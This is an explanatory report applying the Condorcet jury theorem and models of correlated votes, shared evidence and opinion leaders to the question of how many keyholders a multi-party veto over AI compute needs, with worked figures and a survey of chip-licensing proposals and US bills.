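# The Condorcet jury theorem with correlated votes, and how many keyholders an AI compute veto needs

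## The jury theorem and the decision keyholders face

The Condorcet jury theorem is about groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. If each member of a group is right more often than wrong, and the members err independently of one another, then the majority is right more often than a single member would be, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Philosophers use the theorem to defend democracy, and economists and political scientists use it and its later versions to ask how large a jury, a parliament or an advisory panel should be. But people who decide together have usually read the same reports and often trust the same advisers, so their errors may not be independent. Adding voters helps much less when they tend to be wrong on the same occasions.

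The theorem is relevant to a problem in the governance of artificial intelligence. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Some researchers and legislators want people other than the chips' operator to be able to block a large use of them, a power this report calls a compute veto. If a single official holds the veto, one mistake by that official can decide the outcome. The natural remedy is to divide the authority among several keyholders, who are people or institutions whose consent counts toward authorizing or stopping a use of AI compute. How much safety this adds depends on how many keyholders there are, how many of them must agree, and how strongly their errors are correlated.

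### The theorem of 1785

In Condorcet's setting, a group votes on two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each voter has the same competence, p, the probability of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and p is greater than one half. The votes are independent, so knowing that one voter was right doesn't change the probability that another was. The option with more votes wins, and the number of voters, n, is odd to prevent ties.

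Group accuracy is the probability that the group's decision is correct under its voting rule. Write m for the smallest majority, (n + 1)/2. The chance that one particular set of h voters is right and everyone else is wrong is pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and there are C(n, h) ways to pick h voters out of n. Adding up every case in which at least m voters are right gives the group accuracy:

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from m to n

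With three voters of competence 0.75, all three are right with probability 0.422 and exactly two are right with the same probability, so the majority is right with probability 0.844. Below is the same calculation for larger groups, alongside a group of much weaker voters.

| Voters | Group accuracy, competence 0.75 | Group accuracy, competence 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.575 |
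| 5 | 0.896 | 0.593 |
| 7 | 0.929 | 0.608 |
| 9 | 0.951 | 0.621 |

Condorcet drew two conclusions: larger groups are more reliable, and accuracy tends to certainty as the group grows without limit. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the first by adding two voters to a group of n and asking when they change the result. They can do so only if the first n votes were one vote apart. Either a wrong majority led by one vote and both newcomers are right, or a correct majority led by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The rescue has probability p · C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ. The spoiling has probability (1 − p) · C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ. Subtracting one from the other gives

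P(n + 2) = P(n) + (2p − 1) · C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ

The added term is positive whenever p is above one half and below one, so two more voters always help, but each additional pair helps less. At competence 0.75, going from one voter to three adds about nine percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds about two.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends toward p. Since p is above one half, the chance that correct votes fall short of a majority shrinks toward zero.

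The effect of adding voters depends on whether p is above or below one half. At exactly one half, a majority vote is no more accurate than a coin toss. Below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of nine voters with competence 0.45 is right with probability 0.379, which is worse than any one of them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) remarks on how fast accuracy approaches one even when voters are only slightly competent. This is a fair description of an electorate but not of a committee. At competence 0.55, it takes about a hundred independent voters to match three voters at 0.75, which is more keyholders than anyone would appoint.

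The same article calls the second conclusion untenable for real groups, and adds that a jury theorem that implies infallibility may give us reason to doubt its premises. This seems right, because groups with correlated votes often have an accuracy ceiling, a level below certainty that they cannot exceed however many voters join.

### Error correlation

Two voters' errors can be related to any degree, and a single number measures how closely. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation coefficient between two voters' being correct. When both have competence p,

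ρ = [P(both correct) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Independent voters would both be correct with probability p², so the numerator is the excess over that probability. The denominator scales the excess so that ρ equals one when the two voters are always both right or both wrong. (If their competences are p₁ and p₂, p₁p₂ replaces p² and the denominator becomes √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].) Rearranging the formula gives the probability of each outcome for a pair of voters, shown here for competence 0.75.

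| Outcome | Probability | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | p² + ρp(1 − p) | 0.5625 | 0.6375 | 0.75 |
| Only the first correct | (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) | 0.1875 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Only the second correct | (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) | 0.1875 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Both wrong | (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p) | 0.0625 | 0.1375 | 0.25 |

Each voter is right three times in four in every column, so testing the voters one at a time would not reveal the correlation. But at ρ = 0.4, the chance that both are wrong is more than double what it would be if their votes were independent. If the first voter is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability 0.55, compared with 0.25 under independence.

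Voters can agree often without their errors being correlated. Two independent voters of competence 0.75 cast the same vote 62.5% of the time, mostly because both are right. Group accuracy depends on whether their mistakes coincide more often than they would by chance.

Keyholders who never speak to each other are not necessarily independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the assumption that they must be as a plain error. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove common causes, which are anything that influences several votes at once, such as a shared report, adviser or training. If one voter turns out to have been right, the shared report is more likely to have been sound, so the others are more likely to have been right too.

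### Keys and thresholds

A group of keyholders can use any k-of-n threshold, meaning that at least k of the n keyholders must agree before the action happens. With five keyholders, a threshold of three is simple majority rule, a threshold of five requires unanimity, and a threshold of one lets any keyholder act alone.

The effect of a threshold depends on whether inaction blocks compute or allows it. Permission keys must be used before compute may run, so with a four-of-five threshold, any two keyholders can prevent a run by refusing or failing to respond. Stop keys halt compute that is already running, so at the same threshold, two keyholders who fail to respond keep the run going.

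Standard voting theory allows a vote to end undecided. Under Grossi's quota rule for two options, an option wins if its support reaches the quota, and the two tie if neither does. If a group of five with a quota of four splits three to two, the result is a tie. Compute must either run or not run, so the type of key determines what happens after a tie, with permission keys blocking the compute and stop keys allowing it.

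The possible errors are wrongful authorization, which allows an illegitimate use of compute, and wrongful refusal, which blocks a legitimate one. Suppose two keyholders must both approve a request, and each recognises an illegitimate request with probability 0.75. If the request is illegitimate, the chance of wrongful authorization is about 6% when their errors are independent and about 14% when their errors have a correlation of 0.4 (the "both wrong" row of the table above). Requiring more approvals makes wrongful authorization rarer and wrongful refusal more common. The two errors are seldom equally harmful, so there is no special reason to prefer a simple majority.

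### What makes a vote correct

Jury theorems apply only to questions that have a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such decisions "correctness-apt", meaning that some fact independent of the vote makes one option correct. For a criminal jury, that fact is whether the defendant committed the crime, and for keyholders, it is whether the requested use of compute is legitimate. A keyholder votes correctly by authorizing a legitimate use or refusing an illegitimate one.

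The jury theorem works well when a written rule already defines what counts as legitimate. Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed a stated amount of computation without passing a stated safety test. Then there is a correct answer to whether a request complies, and a keyholder's competence is the probability of finding it.

The jury theorem no longer applies when keyholders disagree about values. Two keyholders might accept the same forecast, say a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new model causes a disaster and a good chance that it speeds up medical research, yet one votes to refuse and the other to authorize because they weigh those outcomes differently. Unless there is a further fact about which weighing is right, which philosophers dispute, neither vote is a mistake in the sense the theorem requires. Without such a fact, adding keyholders may make the decision more representative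 but cannot make it more accurate.

Most real mandates would mix the two kinds of question. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the government order an AI system slowed or shut down after certain incidents. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, one trigger is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which investigators can establish. Another is a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which is also a matter of fact but much harder to establish. The order must then be proportionate to the danger, and reasonable people will disagree about that for reasons no evidence can settle.

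The theorem can cover more of the decision if the designer first settles the values in a rule and leaves the keyholders to judge compliance. The hard part is then choosing the rule, because keyholders who apply a bad rule perfectly still have perfect competence by the definition used here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, acknowledges that even after confirming that a model stayed under a limit on training operations, one still needs a separate analysis of whether the limit addresses the danger.

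### Honest mistakes and captured keyholders

A keyholder who studies a request and reaches the wrong conclusion has made an honest mistake. A captured keyholder votes as somebody else wishes, because of a bribe, a threat or loyalty to an employer. Theft of a key has the same effect, since a chip that checks signatures will accept any signature made with that key, including a thief's.

Honest mistakes occur at some rate across all requests, and better evidence or training can lower that rate. But a captured keyholder may vote correctly on a hundred routine requests and wrongly on the one the captor cares about. A competence of 0.75, or even 0.99, measured on past requests therefore gives little protection against capture, and a designer has to estimate that risk separately.

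Both kinds of failure can be correlated. Honest mistakes are usually correlated because keyholders share evidence, as when all five rely on one laboratory's safety report. Capture is correlated when keyholders share exposure, as when the same government appoints several of them or the same company pays them. Suppose the threshold is three of five keyholders, and an attacker can capture each one independently with probability 0.05. The probability of capturing three or more is then about 0.001. If three of the five instead answer to one ministry, which the attacker can capture with probability 0.05, the chance of controlling the vote is at least 0.05, about forty times higher.

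### Who would hold the keys

Engineers have worked more on the locks than anyone has on choosing the keyholders. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into every AI chip. Each circuit keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every authorized operation. The circuit stops the piece of chip logic it controls when the allowance is zero. Petrie chose permission keys because a stop key works only on chips that the keyholders can reach, and there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

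Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network does not shut down legitimate work, but a refusal to renew then takes effect only when the current licence expires. If an attacker destroyed every licensing key, the chips would be permanently useless. Without backups, a k-of-n threshold makes this attack easier, because destroying n − k + 1 keys is enough.

Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to use the licensing key together, to protect against its theft. He mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates, but leaves how the parties should decide outside the paper's scope. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through signed compute licences, states that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. The holder might be a threshold of stakeholder representatives, a regulator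 or an escrow agent, and the proposal treats this choice as a basic assumption about trust rather than an implementation detail. It does not specify how many representatives there should be or how they should vote.

An earlier design comes closest to what a jury theorem could describe. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a secure processor beside each AI chip that enforces agreed rules and accepts new firmware only with the signatures of k out of n authorized parties. If the chip goes too long without an update (three months in their example), the processor blocks it. They worry that this power could ratchet toward ever more intrusive rules, so they would let every chip fall back on a permanently approved set of minimal rules, such as a cap on cluster size. The keyholders vote on rules and seldom on individual uses. With the fallback, chips keep running under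 the minimal rules if the keyholders sign nothing, so the default lies somewhere between that of a permission key and that of a stop key.

Other proposals address shared authority only briefly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines offline licences, computation limits built into chips, and remote or automatic shutdown of very large clusters. An expert panel would revise the limits. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between the rules of an AI agreement, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical means, and covers only the technical means.

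Legislators in the United States have mostly chosen a single decision-maker. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would give the order "in consultation with" the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary would not need their consent, so the stop key would have one keyholder. The company would carry out the order, Anadolu Agency explains, and could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours while the order stayed in force. That request would go to the same secretary, so it would not add an independent vote, though a federal appeals court could review the matter later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power was "far more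 likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. Even if misuse is less likely than he thinks, a single keyholder offers no check on it. By late November 2026 the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The law on chips has moved faster, but toward tracking them. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported AI chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) points out that the act would give no power to disable a chip found in the wrong place. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act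 into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Foster has promised a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify a licence to operate. That would create a permission key, but it is not yet settled who would hold it.

None of these proposals and bills describes a multi-party veto over AI compute that is already in use, though a company or government could be running one without announcing it. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements had yet to be built or stress-tested. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, does have a location tool in service, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and at the end of November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen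 Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, which would be useful evidence for keyholders.

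## When all keyholders rely on the same evidence

Every keyholder would normally receive a location record like Nvidia's, the operator's description of the run, and the results of any safety tests. If a crucial measurement in this shared file is wrong, a majority of keyholders may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

### How secret votes come to be correlated

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) illustrate the problem with a government that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming. It is the end of 2007, and the American housing market is starting to fall. The government will adopt the majority view, and it prevents the economists from communicating, but they are still likely to err together. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will miss the coming crash. The economists may also share a theory, such as a belief that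 the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) are nearly independent. Even the weather could correlate their errors, if it gives them all headaches.

These are all common causes, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in a principle published in 1956. If two events coincide more often than chance would predict, and neither influences the other, they have a common cause. Among cases where that cause is the same, the extra coincidence disappears. Suppose a researcher reviews hundreds of compute requests and finds that when one keyholder erred, the others often erred too. If she then looks only at requests where every common cause was the same, including the file, one keyholder's error no longer helps her predict another's.

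The facts of a case can correlate keyholders' errors. In a handbook chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that one of the two answers is often easier to recognise when it is true. Suppose half of all requests are legitimate, and each keyholder recognises a legitimate request with probability 0.9 and an illegitimate one with probability 0.6. Even if nothing else connects the keyholders, their errors have a correlation of 0.12, because they all do worse on illegitimate requests. A large enough group would still judge both kinds of request almost perfectly, because each keyholder is right more often than wrong about each kind. Misleading evidence can produce a correlation of about the same size but reduce the group's accuracy much more.

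### The 2004 model

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence changes the jury theorem. They call the fact that makes one answer correct "the state of the world". In Condorcet's theorem, the state of the world influences every vote directly, as if each juror had viewed the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue. But real jurors hear the same witnesses, and the law usually requires them to ignore anything they learned elsewhere. In Dietrich and List's model, the state of the world therefore influences the votes only through the shared evidence.

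Shared evidence breaks Condorcet's independence assumption. If an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, she will infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent in Condorcet's sense, learning the first ten would not change her expectation about the eleventh.

For any file, the ideal vote is the one that a perfect reader of the evidence would cast without knowing the truth. This vote can be wrong. For example, a perfect reader may vote to convict an innocent person who has no alibi and whose hair the wind blew to the crime scene. The ideal vote is correct with probability q, so the evidence is misleading with probability 1 − q. Each keyholder casts the ideal vote with probability s, which is assumed to be greater than one half. For a given file, the keyholders' misreadings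 are independent of one another.

A keyholder can then be right in two ways. Either the file is sound and she reads it properly, or the file is misleading and she misreads it. Her competence is qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). The same reasoning gives the accuracy of a majority. Let M(n) be the probability that most of n keyholders cast the ideal vote, which is Condorcet's formula with s in place of p. Then

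Group accuracy = q · M(n) + (1 − q) · [1 − M(n)]

As n grows, M(n) tends to one and group accuracy tends to q. Adding keyholders brings the group closer to the ideal reading of the file but cannot make it more accurate than that reading.

Suppose q is 0.9 and s is 0.8. One keyholder is right with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The table shows what happens as more keyholders join, and compares this with equally competent keyholders who each have a separate file, where whether one file misleads is independent of the others.

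| Keyholders | All read one file | Each reads a separate file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| 7 | 0.873 | 0.920 |
| 9 | 0.884 | 0.943 |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Five keyholders with separate files do slightly better than nine who share a single file, and seven do better than any number who share one.

When keyholders read the same file, their errors pile up more than the low pairwise correlation of 0.17 suggests, because each further error makes it more likely that the file is misleading. A keyholder chosen at random is wrong with probability 0.26, but this rises to 0.73 if three others have already judged the request wrongly.

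Adding readers also makes the group less accurate on misleading files. A lone reader gets such a file right one time in five, by misreading it. Nine readers voting by majority get it right one time in fifty, because the vote overrides most individual misreadings, including the lucky ones. Overall accuracy still improves because misleading files are rare in this example, but all of the improvement comes from the sound files.

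The ceiling stays at q even if reading skill varies from file to file, as long as every keyholder has a better than even chance of reading each file ideally. Dietrich and List suggest a chance of 0.95 for overwhelming evidence and 0.55 for confusing evidence. They also note that earlier models of dependent votes mostly kept Condorcet's limit. In those models, correlation slows the approach to certainty, provided that it isn't too strong, whereas a shared file lowers the limit to q.

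### What a unanimous vote proves

Group accuracy is how often a group will be right, but someone looking at a finished vote wants to know how likely that verdict is to be true. This depends partly on how likely the verdict was before the vote, so the calculation multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the vote as evidence.

Suppose the winning side leads by d votes, and let k = [s/(1 − s)]ᵈ. In Condorcet's model, with every voter's competence equal to s, the vote multiplies the odds by k. With a shared file that misleads equally often in both directions, Dietrich and List's result becomes

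New odds = prior odds × [qk + (1 − q)] / [(1 − q)k + q]

With five unanimous votes, even prior odds, s = 0.8 and q = 0.9, k is 4⁵, or 1,024. Under Condorcet's model, the probability that the verdict is true is 0.999. The shared-file model multiplies the odds by only 8.9, so the probability is 0.899. Adding more keyholders to the unanimous vote cannot raise the multiplier above q/(1 − q), which is 9 here, or the probability above 0.9.

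Most of that evidence comes from the first few votes, and three unanimous keyholders already give a confidence of 0.888. Only the margin matters, so a seven-to-two vote is exactly as strong evidence as a five-to-zero vote. When nine keyholders read the same file, requiring unanimity adds almost no confidence over accepting a seven-to-two split, but it gives every keyholder the power to block.

Dietrich and List apply this to criminal trials. Suppose a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95. If the evidence can never justify a probability above 0.9, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction.

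When illegitimate requests are rare, a unanimous judgment based on a shared file can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose only one request in twenty is illegitimate, and five keyholders all judge a request to be illegitimate. Under Condorcet's model, they are right with probability 0.98. If they share a file, the probability is 0.32, because misleading files about legitimate requests outnumber sound files about illegitimate ones. Refusing may still be wise if an illegitimate use would do far more harm than a delay.

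### Separate files

A designer can divide nine keyholders into three teams of three, give each team its own file, and take the majority of the three teams' majority votes. Each team is right with probability 0.817, as before. If the files are misleading independently of one another, the final decision is right with probability 0.912, compared with 0.884 when all nine read one file. The ceiling rises by more, from 0.9 to 0.972, which is the probability that at least two of the three files are sound.

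The gain comes from the three files, and dividing the keyholders into teams adds almost nothing. If the nine keyholders keep their three files but vote as one body, they are right with probability 0.911. Nine separate files would raise this to 0.943, so teams make sense only when good files are hard to produce.

Three files can easily be separate in name only, and they often will be. Suppose all three draw on the operator's logs, which are false with probability 0.05, and false logs make every file misleading. Each file can also mislead independently for other reasons, so that its overall chance of misleading is still one in ten. Checking any one file would therefore reveal nothing new, but the ceiling falls from 0.972 to 0.942. The three teams are right with probability 0.897, which keeps less than half of the original gain.

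Splitting one file among the keyholders does not solve the problem either. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) describes an intelligence agency that watches two suspects who will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. A different agent watches each suspect, and the agents cannot talk. They share no evidence, but their opinions are still connected once the truth is known. If there was no meeting and the first agent saw his suspect leave, the second suspect must have stayed at home. Majority rule suits this case badly because each agent has only half of the evidence needed. A similar problem would arise if one keyholder saw only how many chips a run used and another saw only what it trained. A majority vote makes sense only if each keyholder's file bears on the whole question.

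### Independence against competence

Dietrich and List's model covers shared evidence, but keyholders' votes have other common causes, including shared theories and training. Holding all the common causes fixed makes the votes independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires, but it also makes it hard to believe the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than wrong.

A keyholder who judges 74% of requests correctly is clearly competent across all requests, but her errors are correlated with her colleagues'. Among illegitimate requests that arrive with a skilfully forged log, her errors may be independent of theirs, because they all face the same forgery and differ only in their private lapses. But she is probably wrong about most of these requests. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but competence less so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy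 calls this the fundamental tension between the two assumptions. They don't contradict each other, but a realistic decision almost never satisfies both.

Dietrich and Spiekermann resolve it by weakening the second assumption. They hold all the common causes fixed and let competence vary from one problem to the next. A problem here means the correct answer together with everything that influences several voters. It is easy if a voter is more likely to be right than wrong about it, and difficult if the reverse is true. They assume only that competence tends to exceed one half, which means that a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, 0.9 at least as common as 0.1, and so on for every such pair.

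Under this assumption, and with equally competent voters, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones. As the group grows, its accuracy converges to the probability of an easy problem plus half the probability of a problem on which each voter is right exactly half the time. If economists face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones, on which each is more likely to be wrong than right, the other 20%, the accuracy of a growing panel approaches 0.8.

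The worked example above, with 90% easy problems at competence 0.8 and 10% difficult ones at competence 0.2, is a special case because competence is exactly as far below one half on difficult problems as it is above one half on easy ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a separate theorem for such cases, which shows that accuracy rises with group size if most problems are easy and falls if most are difficult. They defend the hope that most are easy by observing that a voter who notices she is usually wrong can start reversing her opinions. This is a good argument about her overall record, but it doesn't help her with the rare forged log, because she doesn't know which log is forged.

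The symmetry matters because, without it, a group can be right less often than a single member, even when each member is right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are slightly difficult, with competence 0.49. One voter is right with probability 0.74, but a very large group is right only about half the time, because it gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong. The effect is tiny in a committee of nine, where the majority is right with probability 0.738. It is larger if 60% of requests are easy, with competence 0.95, and 40% are difficult, with competence 0.35. One keyholder is then right with probability 0.71, and a majority of nine with probability 0.67.

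Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, describe the same limit using a "best responder", a hypothetical voter who makes the best possible use of the evidence and circumstances that the real voters share. Under their "best responder" corollary, a group's accuracy approaches this voter's as the group grows. Before appointing more keyholders, designers can therefore ask how often an excellent analyst would reach the wrong conclusion from the same file. If the answer is one time in ten, adding keyholders will not bring the group's error rate below that.

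### Whether the ceiling can be raised

Better evidence raises the ceiling on group accuracy, because the ceiling is the probability that the evidence is sound. For five keyholders with q = 0.9 and s = 0.8, raising q to 0.95 lifts group accuracy from 0.854 to 0.898. Adding four more keyholders instead lifts it to 0.884, and training the original five until each reads the file ideally with probability 0.9 lifts it to 0.893. If the keyholders became perfect readers, they would all cast the same vote and be right with probability 0.9, so one would be enough. Extra keyholders and extra training both reduce the group's misreading, so neither helps much once misreading is rare.

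The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even all the evidence in a criminal trial may not settle whether the defendant is guilty, in which case no way of reading it can guarantee a correct verdict. Mathematics is an exception because logic settles whether a conjecture is true, although mathematicians can still misjudge it. Compute requests are more like trials. Whether a past run exceeded a limit is a definite fact, but the surviving records may fit either answer. Predicting what a new model will do is even harder.

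The ceiling would vanish if every new keyholder could generate new evidence. The encyclopedia's examples are doctors who each run their own test for a virus, and chemists who each run their own experiment on a liquid. If the tests are independent given the truth, and each is more likely right than wrong, then the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, as Condorcet concluded. But something about the patient's body might spoil all the doctors' tests, and the liquid's acidity might spoil all the chemists' experiments. Keyholders who each test a model themselves would face a similar risk if the operator chose which version they could test. Independent testing is still well worth having, because it removes many common causes even if it can't remove them all.

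Choosing a diverse group of keyholders who interpret evidence differently cannot raise accuracy above 0.9, because diversity does not make misleading evidence sound. The model already assumes that the keyholders' misreadings are independent, which is why accuracy rises from 0.74 toward 0.9. Real keyholders' misreadings may be less independent. Suppose one file in twenty contains sound evidence that most keyholders would misread because they all trained in the same way. The ceiling then falls to 0.85. Diversity can prevent this loss, which is a good reason to recruit keyholders from different professions.

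Some differences of interpretation help more, but only because they bring in evidence from outside the file. For example, an engineer who once caught a company forging its power records may notice the same pattern in a new request. If the other keyholders don't know about that pattern, they will probably outvote her, so the group benefits only if she can tell them or if her vote alone can block the request.

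### When the operator writes the report

So far we have assumed that the evidence is equally likely to mislead whether or not the request is legitimate. That is a poor assumption when every keyholder depends on the operator's own report. A dishonest operator will work hard to make an illegitimate run look ordinary, while an honest one wants the report to be clear.

Dietrich and List's model allows for this, since it has a separate probability of sound evidence for each state of the world. Suppose that 95% of requests are legitimate, and that the report points to the truth with probability 0.98 for a legitimate request and 0.4 for an illegitimate one. Each keyholder still reads the report ideally with probability 0.8, and the majority decides.

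| Keyholders | Chance of authorizing a legitimate request | Chance of refusing an illegitimate request | Accuracy over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.440 | 0.771 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.421 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.412 | 0.899 |
| 9 | 0.961 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

As the group grows, its overall accuracy rises from 0.77 to 0.93, and it interferes with honest operators much less often. It also becomes slightly worse at stopping illegitimate uses, which is the purpose of the veto. The numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever most illegitimate requests come with a convincing report. Anyone who counted only the share of correct decisions would recommend adding keyholders and miss the problem.

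Unanimous approval is also weak evidence of legitimacy in this example. It raises the probability that the request is legitimate from 0.95 to at most 0.969, however many keyholders vote. If dishonest operators could make their reports look sound as often as honest operators do, approval would leave the probability at 0.95.

So the sources of the keyholders' information matter more than the number of keyholders. Records kept by the chip maker would help, because the operator doesn't write them, although knowing where chips are gives little information about what they compute. Power readings taken by a utility and tests run by the keyholders would also help. Each source still needs checking for a hidden link to the operator, who may control the meter or the network that carries the data. Even keyholders with excellent, separate evidence can approve the wrong thing if, when they vote, they all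 sign what one falsified display shows them.

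## When keyholders follow one voice

Giving keyholders separate evidence achieves little if they vote with whichever colleague they most respect. An opinion leader is a person or system whose judgment other voters tend to adopt. On a panel of keyholders, it could be a former regulator, the one engineer who understands the chips, or software that everyone consults. The idea is old in this literature. Grofman, Owen and Feld's *13 theorems in search of truth* includes a symbol for the probability that a voter sides with an "opinion leader".

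### Copying the leader

The standard model dates from 1989, when the statistician Philip Boland discussed it in a paper of his own and in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, written with Proschan and Tong. One of the n voters is the leader, who votes on her own judgment. Each of the others copies her with probability π and otherwise votes on his own judgment. Every voter's own judgment, including the leader's, is right with probability p, independently of the rest.

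A follower's chance of being right then depends on whether the leader is right:

If the leader is right: π + (1 − π)p

If the leader is wrong: (1 − π)p

The first probability is always above one half, so a very large group gets the answer right whenever its leader does. When she is wrong, a follower can be right only by ignoring her and judging correctly. A very large group then overrules her if (1 − π)p is above one half, and otherwise repeats her mistake. Rearranging gives the condition for a growing group to become infallible:

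π < 1 − 1/(2p)

Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the same limit on how often voters can copy their leader. The limit is 0.167 for voters of competence 0.6, 0.375 for voters of competence 0.8, and 0.5 for voters who would never make a mistake alone. If voters copy more often than this, a very large group is only as accurate as its leader.

Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extend the result to voters of unequal competence and to questions with more than two answers. Their limit is Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which the average voter favours the right answer over its strongest rival. With two answers, Δ is 2p − 1, which gives the limit above. The limit does not depend on the leader's competence. If voters copy the leader less often than this limit, a large enough group will be right even if the leader is always wrong.

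Suppose p is 0.8 and followers copy half the time, which is above the limit of 0.375. Each follower is right with probability 0.9 when the leader is right and 0.4 when the leader is wrong.

| Keyholders, including the leader | Majority right if leader is right | Majority right if leader is wrong | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.160 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.179 | 0.833 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.835 |
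| 9 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.834 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.826 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.803 |

Five independent keyholders of the same competence would be right with probability 0.942, so copying lowers this group's accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Copying also removes nearly all the benefit of adding people. Going from three keyholders to nine raises accuracy by one point, compared with more than eight if they voted independently.

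Accuracy peaks at seven because adding keyholders has two opposing effects when the leader is wrong. It reduces the weight of her own vote, but it also adds followers who are usually wrong when she is. In a group of three, both of the others must be right to outvote her. In a group of five, only three of the other four must be right, which is a little more likely. But Condorcet's theorem works in reverse for voters who are usually wrong, so as more followers join, the second effect outweighs the first and the chance of outvoting her shrinks toward zero. When she is right, larger groups have almost no accuracy left to gain.

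The limit of 0.375 matters much less to a committee than to an electorate. Nine keyholders are right with probability 0.880 if they copy with probability 0.35, and 0.863 if they copy with probability 0.4. As the group grew, the first figure would approach 1 and the second would fall toward 0.8, but with nine members the two are close. A designer should aim for as little copying as possible, even if the estimated rate is already below 0.375.

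Copying is also easy to miss in voting records. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the error correlation between two followers is π², the square of the probability that a follower copies the leader. The correlation is only 0.25 when followers copy half the time, and 0.14 when they copy at the limit of 0.375. The correlation between a follower and the leader is π, which is larger, so copying is easier to detect by comparing the other voters with a suspected leader than with each other.

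### When a leader helps

The philosopher David Estlund objected that a leader need not make voters less independent at all. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, describes two voters and a leader who doesn't vote. The leader is right with probability 0.8. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 and agrees with the leader with probability 0.6. These are the probabilities of the possible outcomes:

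| | Both voters right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

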